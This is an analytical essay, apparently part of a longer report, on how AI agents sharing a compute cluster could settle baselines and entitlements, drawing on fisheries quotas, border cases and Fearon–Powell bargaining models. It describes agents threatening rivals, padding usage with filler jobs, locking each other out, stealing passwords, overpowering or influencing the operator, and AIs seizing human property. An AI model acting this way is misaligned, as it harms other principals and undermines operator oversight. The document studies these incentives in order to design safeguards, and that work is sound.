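Even if agents A and B agree on how to divide a cluster, they need a cut-off date after which new acts no longer change their entitlements. Suppose the operator has never allotted any hours, and the agents agree to split idle hours equally. In January, A uses 40 GPU-hours a day, B uses 20 and 40 sit idle. In February, B acquires a tool that could disrupt A's jobs, so A cuts back to 30 hours to avoid trouble and B expands to 30. If the operator fixes holdings at the end of January, A and B start from 40 and 20 and settle at 60 and 40. If it uses February's figures, they start from 30 each and settle at 50 each. The February baseline includes the effect of B's threat, which the usage records don't show.

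Fixing holdings earlier, before any agent has built up threats, also has problems. The agents may not know yet what will be valuable. If agents sharing a cluster divide only its GPU-hours, they can still fight over memory if it later becomes the bottleneck. Ignorance can make agreement easier, because an agent that can't tell which division will favor it has little reason to hold out for one. But some of the agents that will need the cluster don't exist yet, so they can't object to a division that leaves them nothing. And if holdings go to whoever claims them by a certain date, every agent has a reason to rush its claims.

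### Races to claim

When the first claimant keeps something, agents tend to claim it too early. Suppose an agent can acquire an unowned storage system by spending 100 to set it up. Using it is worth 5 a month now, rising by 5% a month, and agents discount later payoffs by 10% a month. All its future use is then worth 5 / (0.10 − 0.05) = 100 today, so an agent that claims it now just breaks even.

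An agent with no rivals should wait about 14 months before claiming the system. Each month of delay saves it 10 in interest on the set-up cost, and until then a month of use is worth less than that. This plan has a present value of 25. With rivals, an agent that waits gets nothing, so one of them claims the system today and the 25 is lost.

The loss is smaller when the agents are unequal. If A could set up the system for 80 while B still needed 100, A would only need to claim it just before B would. A would gain 20, compared with about 31 if it had no rival. So races between equals waste the most, and copies of the same model with the same tools would be nearly equal.

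The Pacific whiting fishery used to have a race like this every year. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, explains in *Pacific Dawn v. Pritzker* (2016) that regulators capped the total catch and closed the season when boats reached the cap, so permit holders fished as intensively as they could from opening day.

Announcing a cut-off date in advance can also make agents race to increase their holdings. Suppose the operator says on March 1 that each agent's average use in March will become its entitlement for a year. Agents pay $1 for each GPU-hour they use, and an entitlement to one hour a day is worth 50 cents a day after that cost. Running one useless hour a day throughout March costs $31 and earns $182.50 over the year, so both agents run filler jobs until the cluster is full. If they are equally quick, each adds 20 hours a day to its 30 and ends up with 50. They would have settled at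 50 each anyway, without spending $1,240 on filler. If B is quicker and takes all 40 idle hours, it ends up with 70.

### Setting the date in the past

If the operator instead announces on March 1 that January's use will count, agents gain nothing by running filler jobs in March. Agents that expect such an announcement might pad their use beforehand, but the operator can make this expensive by averaging use over a long period. Padding by an hour a day costs $1 a day, so with these numbers it loses money if the period is longer than about 183 days.

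US fisheries regulators use past dates to discourage boats from fishing more just to earn bigger quotas. In the early 2000s, they considered replacing the race to catch whiting with individual quotas based on each boat's catch history. In January 2004, they announced a "control date" of November 6, 2003, and warned that later catches might not count. The quotas took effect in 2011, based on boats' catches up to 2003 and processing plants' purchases up to 2004.

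By then, some companies' share of the fishery had changed a lot. The fishing company Pacific Dawn and a processor had been much more active in the years just before 2010, and they sued to have those years counted. They pointed out that 34 permit holders, almost 20% of those who received quota, no longer fished for whiting. Courthouse News reported that Pacific Dawn called this a windfall at the expense of companies that depended on the fishery. The regulators replied that most of the 34 had fished elsewhere or held their permits as an investment, and that only 1.5% of permits were truly inactive.

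In December 2011 a district court ruled against the regulators because they hadn't explained why boats and processors had different dates, and in February 2012 it sent the matter back to them. The regulators then explained that processors had not known until 2005 that the date might apply to them, and couldn't move in and out of fisheries as easily as boats. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit upheld both dates, though it doubted that catches from 2003 could count as "present participation", which the law required regulators to consider. The court accepted the regulators' argument that dropping a control date would reward those who had ignored it and encourage people to fish harder when future control dates were announced.

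Regulators can make this harder for themselves by not committing to the date. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) set a control date of February 11, 2025, for boats that take paying anglers out for summer flounder and three other kinds of fish. The notice appeared in August, when anyone with a registered vessel could still get a permit. It also says that the regional council may use other criteria or do nothing. An operator that reserved the same freedom would weaken the deterrent considerably. In the earlier example, agents would still gain from running filler jobs in March if they thought there was more than a 17% chance that the operator would drop January and use March.

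A past date will always be unfair to some agents. It penalizes an agent whose machines happened to be down on that date, and one that grew afterwards for good reasons without knowing that its growth wouldn't count. The longer the operator takes to put the rule into effect, the more agents will be treated unfairly.

### Acts after the date

Courts that settle territorial disputes have a similar problem, because each state has a reason to plant flags and pass laws that strengthen its case. They therefore choose a critical date and give later acts little or no weight.

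The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928) concerned an island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. Spain had ceded the Philippines to the United States in 1898, and the treaty's boundary included the island. But when an American general visited in 1906, he found that the Dutch considered it theirs. The arbitrator, Max Huber, treated 1898 as the critical moment because Spain could only cede what it owned. He excluded events after 1906, as both governments had agreed in 1915. He used events between 1898 and 1906 only as evidence about the years before 1898, and noted that the Dutch had governed the island in much the same way before and after that date.

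The Netherlands won because it had governed the island openly and without challenge, for example by taxing the islanders, while Spain could show little more than that it had probably discovered it. Huber also required Dutch rule to have lasted long enough before 1898 for a rival to find out about it. The same condition would be sensible for AI agents, since otherwise an agent could seize hours the night before the cut-off date.

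In *The Minquiers and Ecrehos Case* (1953), the International Court of Justice ruled for the United Kingdom in its dispute with France over two groups of islets near Jersey. France proposed fixing the date at 1839, when the two countries had signed a fishing agreement, a date that would have excluded more than a century of British acts. The United Kingdom proposed 1950, when they agreed to go to court. The court found that there had been no dispute over the islets until France claimed them in 1886 and 1888. It still considered later acts, unless a state had taken them to improve its legal position, because activity on the islets had developed gradually before the dispute and had continued in a similar way.

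An operator could apply the same test to usage records. If A's use had grown by 2% a month for a year and continued at that rate after the cut-off date, A probably wasn't trying to influence the division. But the operator would have to judge motives, and an agent that knew about the test could make an attempt to gain a larger share look like steady growth. For something as easy to measure as GPU-hours, a strict cut-off seems better.

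If the critical date depends on when a dispute began, whoever holds the territory may deny that there is a dispute. South Korea controls the islands called Dokdo in Korean and Takeshima in Japanese, which Japan also claims. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The "Critical Date" of the Takeshima Dispute*, South Korea maintains that no dispute exists and has rejected three Japanese proposals to go to court. The article, which takes Japan's side, accuses South Korea of strengthening its control in the meantime to create a fait accompli. Agents could avoid this problem by tying the date to something neither controls, such as the operator's calendar.

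### Agreeing on a rule before knowing the details

Former colonies needed a date that no new state could move, and they used the moment of independence. Under the principle of *uti possidetis juris*, a new state keeps the boundaries it had at that moment, even if they had only separated districts of the same empire. In *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986), the International Court of Justice said the principle "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". It therefore also preserves any faults in those boundaries.

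The court acknowledged that this rule seems to conflict with the right of peoples to determine their own future. But African leaders had chosen the rule when they met in Cairo in 1964, because they could have lost their new independence by fighting over borders. Their reasoning is close to Lindsay's argument for leaving settled property alone.

Burkina Faso and Mali both accepted the judgment, and a joint commission then marked out the border, according to Sovereign Limits' *Burkina Faso–Mali*. The choice of date had hardly mattered, because the two states had proposed slightly different dates in 1959 and 1960 but agreed that the border hadn't moved between those dates. Their dispute was about where it had been. Burkina Faso and Niger had a similar dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICJ settles boundary dispute between Burkina Faso and Niger* (2013) reports that Burkina Faso relied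 on a 1927 colonial order, while Niger argued that parts of it were too imprecise and wanted to use a 1960 map. Agents can avoid most such arguments by signing a copy of the usage records on the cut-off date.

The Antarctic Treaty freezes territorial claims as they stood when it took effect, without deciding who owns what. Seven of its signatories had claims, some of them overlapping, and the United States and Russia maintain that they have a basis for claims of their own, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. Under Article IV, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1961), nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. By 2013 all seven still maintained their claims, but none had directly challenged Antarctica's international status, according to the James Martin Center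 for Nonproliferation Studies (2013).

Freezing claims in Antarctica removes the incentive to build a base just to support a claim, but it provides no baseline for bargaining. It can work there because scientists from every country can do research while the claims stay frozen. A and B, however, need to know who can run jobs tonight. They could still use this approach for a small disputed part of the cluster by splitting ten contested hours equally and agreeing that neither agent's use of them will count as evidence.

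### Early claims as commitments

A cut-off date is of little use if the agents have already committed to incompatible demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how this might happen between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who both want a resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. A program can take the other side's program into account. T is the first time both know which single program the other has committed to. After T, they either reach compatible demands and divide the resource, or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% and 70%, and do whatever they had planned for that case.

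T depends on when the agents commit and how quickly they can verify each other's commitments, not on a calendar date. Before T, an agent can prepare, for example by thinking more or finding better ways to bind itself. It can also make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without choosing one. Alice might commit to never accepting less than half, or leave the decision to a successor that she has trained to reason in a certain way.

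Commitments can also be conditional. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree.

Claiming a holding early can amount to making a demand. If A announces that it owns 70 of the 100 hours and will fight for them, it is demanding 70 hours, even though it phrases the demand as a statement about property. Suppose each agent can either claim 70 hours now or wait for a joint division of 50 each. If only one claims, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both claim, the standoff leaves them with 10 each. An agent does better by claiming if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the other will. If both put that chance at 20%, both claim and both get 10. DiGiovanni's model allows for mistakes like this because it doesn't assume that the agents predict each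 other correctly or reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only its own choice.

One defense is to avoid hearing the other side's claims. Bob has a reason to commit early to a high demand only if he expects it to influence Alice. If she avoids learning about it until she can make the commitment she wants, his demand gains him nothing. But Bob may do the same, and then each could commit to a high demand without knowing about the other's. An operator could make this safer by collecting sealed claims, opening them all at once and settling any conflicts from the usage records, ignoring anything the agents had announced beforehand.

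DiGiovanni's model has no operator, and it assumes only two agents, fully credible commitments and no private information. It is therefore more useful for identifying how an early claim could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

A jointly accepted date differs from a lock-in mainly in what happens when the other side refuses. A can offer to treat January's holdings as settled if B does too. If B refuses, neither is bound and B is no worse off. If A instead declares that January's holdings are settled and that it will fight anyone who disagrees, B faces a threat, even if January is a fair date. A also shouldn't be able to search its records for its busiest month and propose that month as the date. The African states' pledge in Cairo was a partial commitment that avoided both problems, because the states made it together and applied the same rule to every border, including those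 whose exact course they still had to work out.

### A date for A and B

Suppose it is March 1, and the operator wants to fix A's and B's holdings for a year from April 1. It could use any of three months:

| Month that counts | A starts from | B starts from | They settle at | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 | 60–40 | Ignores any real change in need since then |
| February | 30 | 30 | 50–50 | Includes the effect of B's threat |
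| March | 50 | 50 | 50–50 | Agents spend $1,240 on filler jobs |

January 31 is the best cut-off date here because it comes before both B's tool and the announcement. The operator may not know about the tool, so it has reason to choose a date well before the announcement rather than the day before. It can also average use over the 184 days from August to January so that padding doesn't benefit an agent. If A used 40 hours and B used 20 throughout, the average gives the same result.

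The operator should then offer this date to both agents, have them sign the records, and commit to keeping it. It can allow exceptions, such as leaving out weeks when an agent's machines were down, but it should explain them at the start. It should also check how A came to use 40 hours, because if A had driven B out in July, this date would preserve the result.

The operator also has to provide for agents that don't exist yet. The managers of Alaska's halibut and sablefish had a similar problem with people who had no record of fishing. They gave quotas only to those who had landed fish between 1988 and 1990 (*Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, 1996). The Seldovia Village Tribe (1991) had objected that its members couldn't afford to enter the fishery on equal terms with outside boats, and asked for a community quota. The final rule, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Pacific Halibut Fisheries;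 Groundfish of the Gulf of Alaska*, included a program only for communities in western Alaska, which excluded Seldovia, in the south.

Suppose three other principals might each start an agent on the cluster this year. Each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, and each agent would need 8 hours a day. A reserve of 16 hours is enough unless all three arrive, so it has a 7 in 8 chance of being enough. The operator takes the reserve from the 40 idle hours, and A and B split the other 24, which brings their totals to 52 and 32. The operator lends A and B half of the reserve each until newcomers need it.

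| New agents | A's hours | B's hours | New agents' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One | 56 | 36 | 8 |
| Two | 52 | 32 | 16 |

A third newcomer would have to buy hours or wait until the next year, unless the reserve were raised to 24. Because the operator lends out unused hours, A and B would lose little from the larger reserve unless all three newcomers arrived, but A and B would have fewer hours they could count on for long jobs.

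Agents that don't exist yet can't defend the reserve, so A and B must not be able to sell it or vote to divide it between themselves. A also shouldn't be able to claim part of it by starting a new agent, which is another reason to count all agents under common control as one.

The operator also has to say now how it will renew the holdings next year. If it bases them on this year's use, agents will have a reason to run filler jobs all year. It should start from this year's entitlements instead, leaving out the hours that A and B borrowed from the reserve.

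## Keeping entitlements in force when power shifts

Suppose agents A and B agree to split a cluster's 100 daily GPU-hours evenly when neither could easily beat the other. Six months later, A's principal moves A to a much better model. The records still entitle each agent to 50 hours, but A could now probably lock B out of the cluster. A may stop accepting 50 hours if it could get more by fighting, and B may act differently before the upgrade if it expects this.

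### How far power can shift before a division fails

Most of the theory here is about war between states. Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting destroys things, there is normally some division that both sides prefer to a fight. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a simple model for finding these divisions.

Suppose the winner of a fight would get the whole cluster for good, but the fight would destroy a fraction d of its value. If A wins with probability p, it expects a share of p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). A will accept a share x only if x is at least p(1 − d). B will accept the remaining 1 − x only if that is at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so x can be at most p(1 − d) + d. The stable range for A's share therefore runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. If a fight would destroy 30% of the cluster's value, the range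 moves like this:

| A's chance of winning | Hours A expects from fighting | Stable range for A's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 21–51 |
| 50% | 35 | 35–65 |
| 70% | 49 | 49–79 |
| 80% | 56 | 56–86 |
| 90% | 63 | 63–93 |

A will accept an even split until its chance of winning a fight passes about 71%. At 80%, A expects 56 hours from fighting, so it won't settle for 50. Under an unequal split, the side with less will fight at lower odds. If A had 60 hours and B had 40, B would challenge the split once its chance of winning passed 57%, while A would accept it until its own chance passed 86%.

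The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the fraction of the value that fighting destroys. If an agent could take over the cluster by stealing a password, with only 10% of the value lost, either side would expect to gain more by fighting than by accepting an even split once its chance of winning passed 56%.

The agents also have to roughly agree on each one's chance of winning. If A puts its chance at 80% and B puts its own at 70%, they expect 56 and 49 hours, or 105 in total, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon notes that each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so asking them won't resolve the disagreement.

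Powell adds that guarding against attack also uses up resources. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 42 hours from a fight. It holds 50 hours but spends 10 a day guarding them, which leaves 40. A would do better to attack and get rid of the threat, even though 50 is well inside the stable range. In 1953, President Eisenhower appears to have weighed a similar argument for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force.

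### Why the weaker side may attack first

Now suppose A has only a 30% chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance after tomorrow's upgrade. If B fights today, it can expect 49 hours a day on average. After the upgrade, A will insist on at least 56, which leaves B at most 44. A would promise to stay at 50, because an attack today would leave it with only 21 hours on average. But A will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, and B knows this. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem. B fears the peace it will have to accept after the upgrade, rather than a later attack, as Fearon argues for declining states.

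A could try to appease B by giving it all 100 hours today. This fails if B values each day at more than about 91% of the day before. At 95%, for example, A's best offer is equivalent to 46.8 hours a day for B, still less than 49.

In Powell's model, a patient party attacks early if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d / (1 − d), or 43 percentage points when d is 0.3. In the table, a rise in A's chance from 30% to 80% moves the stable range for A's share from 21–51 hours to 56–86, so no single division works both before and after the upgrade. A rise from 50% to 80% moves the range from 35–65 to 56–86, and a division that gave A between 56 and 65 hours from the start would survive the change. But B would then give up hours on account of strength that A doesn't have yet.

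This threshold assumes that A will later take only the minimum it would otherwise fight for. In Fearon's model, the stronger side makes the demands and leaves the other with no more than it could get by fighting, which for B would be 14 hours. If B is patient enough, it then has a reason to attack before almost any shift in power. An entitlement that limits what A can demand after its upgrade therefore also protects A, because it removes B's reason to attack first.

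Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Suppose A's chance of winning rises by 10 points a day for five days instead of jumping by 50. A can give B all the hours during those days and take 56 a day afterwards. If B values each day at 95% of the day before, that offer is worth about 56.7 hours a day to B, more than the 49 it expects from attacking. By the time the concessions stop, B is too weak to gain from an attack. Replacing an agent's model is a sudden shift, but an operator can spread out its effect by giving the new model its permissions in stages. States may not have this choice. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

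The rising side can also limit its own strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. If A accepted restrictions that kept its chance of winning at 70% after the upgrade, its stable range would be 49–79. An even split would then be stable before and after the upgrade, and B would get 50 hours by waiting and 49 by attacking.

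Some concessions themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed. Powell finds that this problem leads to fighting only when a single concession greatly changes the odds of winning. B can safely sell A a few GPU-hours at a time, but it can't hand over control of the job queue gradually, because an agent either has that control or doesn't. If gaining control would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 95%, B would be unwise to trade it for any number of hours.

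A large advantage to striking first can make every division unstable. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whichever agent attacked first had more than a 71% chance of winning, each would expect to get more than 50 hours by attacking, and no division can give both more than 50. The threat of future retaliation doesn't deter an attack that would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. But two agents that could instantly revoke each other's access would be much more like the gunslingers than most states are, so the operator should delay such changes or require its own approval for them.

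### Which divisions need the least enforcement

Penalties for attacking may still protect an agreed division that is no longer within the stable range. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which divisions need the smallest penalties.

In his main example, two people can make something worth $1, but either could steal it unfinished and sell it for $0.60. A thief faces a penalty worth m. Someone who expects to receive x will leave the product alone if x is at least 0.60 − m. The person with the smaller share is the most tempted, so that share determines the penalty:

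| Division | Smallest penalty that prevents theft |
|---|---|
| 50–50 | $0.10 |
| 60–40 | $0.20 |
| 70–30 | $0.30 |

If larger penalties place a greater burden on society, the even split can be maintained with the least burden. If enforcement instead relies on a fixed chance that any attempt to grab more will end the cooperation, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is easiest to sustain. If that chance starts at zero and rises faster and faster with the size of the grab, the Nash solution is easiest to sustain. These two solutions differ from the even split only when the parties have different attitudes to risk.

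The norm that needs the smallest penalty also rewards the ability to steal. If the second person has to spend $0.05 to steal, that norm gives the first person $0.525 and the second $0.475, with a penalty of $0.075. An even split would still work, but it would need a penalty of $0.10. The extra $0.025 seems worth accepting to avoid rewarding people who are better at theft. Tatur doesn't explain how such norms would arise, so his result is a better guide to what an operator should choose than to what agents would settle on by themselves.

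People may also hold on to old entitlements after circumstances change. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) reports a bargaining experiment in which there was no longer enough to meet everyone's claims. The old claims still strongly affected opening offers, concessions, how long the bargaining took and whether people reached agreement. Gächter and Riedl call such a claim a "moral property right", which influences bargaining whatever the negotiators' legal rights.

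If AI agents behaved similarly, an agent that still thought of 50 hours as its fair share might not demand 56 as soon as it could. But if the cluster shrank, agents might waste days arguing over hours that no longer existed. Suppose A holds 60 hours and B holds 40, and failures cut the total to 70. Cutting both in proportion gives A 42 and B 28. Taking 15 hours from each gives A 45 and B 25. A will prefer the second rule and B the first, so they should choose one before they know whether there will be a shortage.

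### Would advanced AIs respect existing property?

So far we have assumed that an agent considers each fight by itself. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that taking one party's property also endangers the attacker's own. For example, Alaska has about $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. In this view, the security of property is a focal point that protects both weak and strong owners.

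Assadi concludes that AIs that own property would have a reason to respect people's property too. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's model, this argument doesn't require people to have anything useful to sell. Assadi also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 2009 that sharing a law with future robots matters more than sharing their values. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to retire in, where you would mostly want people who respect your property.

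Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from a hen. Similarly, AIs could honor one another's property and take people's without any of them feeling less secure. AIs might also be able to establish trust by inspecting each other's minds or redesigning themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or two AIs could jointly build a third to represent them. People couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell which of the proposed designs would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the world to a city whose laws give mice most of the property, an arrangement they wouldn't expect to last.

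Assadi says that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan suggests that AIs could let only those who still do useful work keep their property. Assadi answers that most AIs will expect newer models to make them obsolete one day, so they wouldn't want such a rule. Even an AI without that fear might hold back, because weaker AIs could refuse to work for it at the old wages.

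Filan also points out that conquest could be more tempting for AIs than for people, since the winner could run copies of itself on the loser's machines. Assadi answers that computers are much easier to break than land, so an AI about to lose its data center could destroy it first. In Powell's model, this would raise d and widen the stable range.

History gives some support to both sides. Assadi notes that Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a man selling ice cream on the beach, though it is vastly more sophisticated than he is, and that most conquerors left much of the existing property in place. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where European settlers had never shared a system of property with the inhabitants, who had far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. In the United States, Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees, which made other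 tribes less willing to trust American offers. Filan worries about a similar chain reaction among AIs, in which each has perhaps a 0.5% chance of taking someone's property and the first to do so makes it easier for the rest. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would take property is 39%.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have the stronger argument about people. "AIs respect AIs" is as simple a rule as "everyone respects everyone", and an AI that sees people lose their property should worry only if it thinks other AIs group it with people. Assadi's point about obsolescence makes that worry more plausible, but the point depends on AIs thinking far ahead.

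The disagreement matters less for two AI agents, because both sides accept that several AIs of similar ability could have reason to respect one another's holdings. If inspection worked, it would also solve the commitment problem between A and B, because B could check that A's new model would keep to 50 hours. But A and B currently hold those hours on behalf of their principals, so if AIs stopped respecting people's property, the agents would need some other basis for their entitlements.

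### How Assadi's conditions look in late 2026

Assadi's argument holds only if no single AI dominates, AIs join the human economy gradually, and AIs can't coordinate perfectly. An AI that could do everything it needed by itself would have no reason to fear how others might react.

Assadi estimates a 5–10% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips. Progress speeds up if software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles. Assadi thinks this is about as likely as not to have been true of AI recently, but less likely to hold if the supply of chips stayed fixed and AIs had to generate all their own data. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so the feedback loop has at least begun. That makes 5–10% look rather low, though it's unclear whether progress would keep accelerating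 with a fixed number of chips. No single AI dominates yet, as several companies have models of broadly similar strength.

The case for gradual integration has become outdated faster. In a post last edited in January 2026, Assadi pointed out that the best models still struggled to shop online and book flights. Agents now make purchases for their users, but the law has hardly begun to let them own property, so most are joining the economy with nothing of their own to lose.

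Coordination is still far from perfect, at least among the agents researchers have tested. Xie and colleagues' agents often took resources from other tasks, and most of Kumar and colleagues' agents rarely settled on a shared rule. Bin Tareaf's naming games suggest that copies of one model agree more easily, so this condition could fail first among agents from the same developer.

### Enforcement and revision

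When power shifts, an operator can enforce the old division or revise it. Suppose A and B again start with 50 hours each and equal chances of winning. A is considering an investment that would raise its chance to 80%.

With third-party enforcement, the operator's scheduler never gives A more than 50 hours. A gains nothing by becoming stronger than B, though it could gain by becoming able to overpower or influence the operator. Powell compares enforcement to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't ignore the ruling.

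Penalties work when the operator can't block an attack but can punish it. With an 80% chance of winning, A expects 56 hours from fighting, so a penalty worth slightly more than 6 hours a day is enough to protect the even split. If A's chance then rose to 90%, it would expect 63 hours, and that penalty would no longer be enough. A penalty of just over 20 hours a day would deter A even if it were certain to win. If the operator catches only half of all attacks, it has to double these figures. It should also collect a deposit in advance, because an agent that has just taken over the cluster may refuse to accept a penalty. The reactions of other agents can also deter attacks. If A would lose more than 6 hours' worth of trade with them by attacking B, the even split is safe at 80% without any formal penalty.

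A scheduled revision, such as a yearly review, lets the division follow changes in need. If the review uses a formula that doesn't depend on power, such as each principal's contribution to the cluster's costs, A has no reason to arm. But if the agents bargain again and split equally the hours they save by not fighting, A gets 71 hours a day when it has an 80% chance of winning a fight. Each 10-point increase in that chance gains an agent 7 more hours a day, so agents would arm shortly before each review.

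Revision on demand lets an agent reopen the division whenever it likes, which is the kind of renegotiation Buchanan expected. If A can demand a full new bargain, it again gets 71 hours, without waiting for the review. B would be left with 29, but it expects 35 from fighting while the two are still equal. Although the rule is meant to prevent fights, a patient B would therefore attack before A had finished arming.

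A more limited version would change the division only when it falls outside the stable range, and then only as far as the nearest edge. A would get 56 hours and B would keep 44, which is better for B than attacking early.

| Rule | A's hours if its chance reaches 80% | Does it reward a buildup of power? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator enforces the split | 50 | Only power over the operator |
| Penalty of just over 20 hours a day | 50 | No, if A can't escape the penalty |
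| Scheduled revision by a formula that ignores power | 50 | No, if someone enforces the result |
| Scheduled revision by bargaining | 71 | Yes, especially just before a review |
| Revision on demand by bargaining | 71 | Yes, at any time |
| Revision on demand, to the edge of the stable range | 56 | Only once A's chance passes 71% |

The rules that give an agent nothing for building up its strength all need an enforcer strong enough to uphold them. Without one, B could lose many hours by refusing to revise the split. If A attacked with an 80% chance of winning, B would expect to end up with only 14 hours, so it does much better by giving up 6 of its 50. Even this limited rule encourages A to exaggerate its strength, since claiming a 90% chance would get it 63 hours. The operator, or a tester that both agents trust, should therefore measure what A can do before anyone revises the split.
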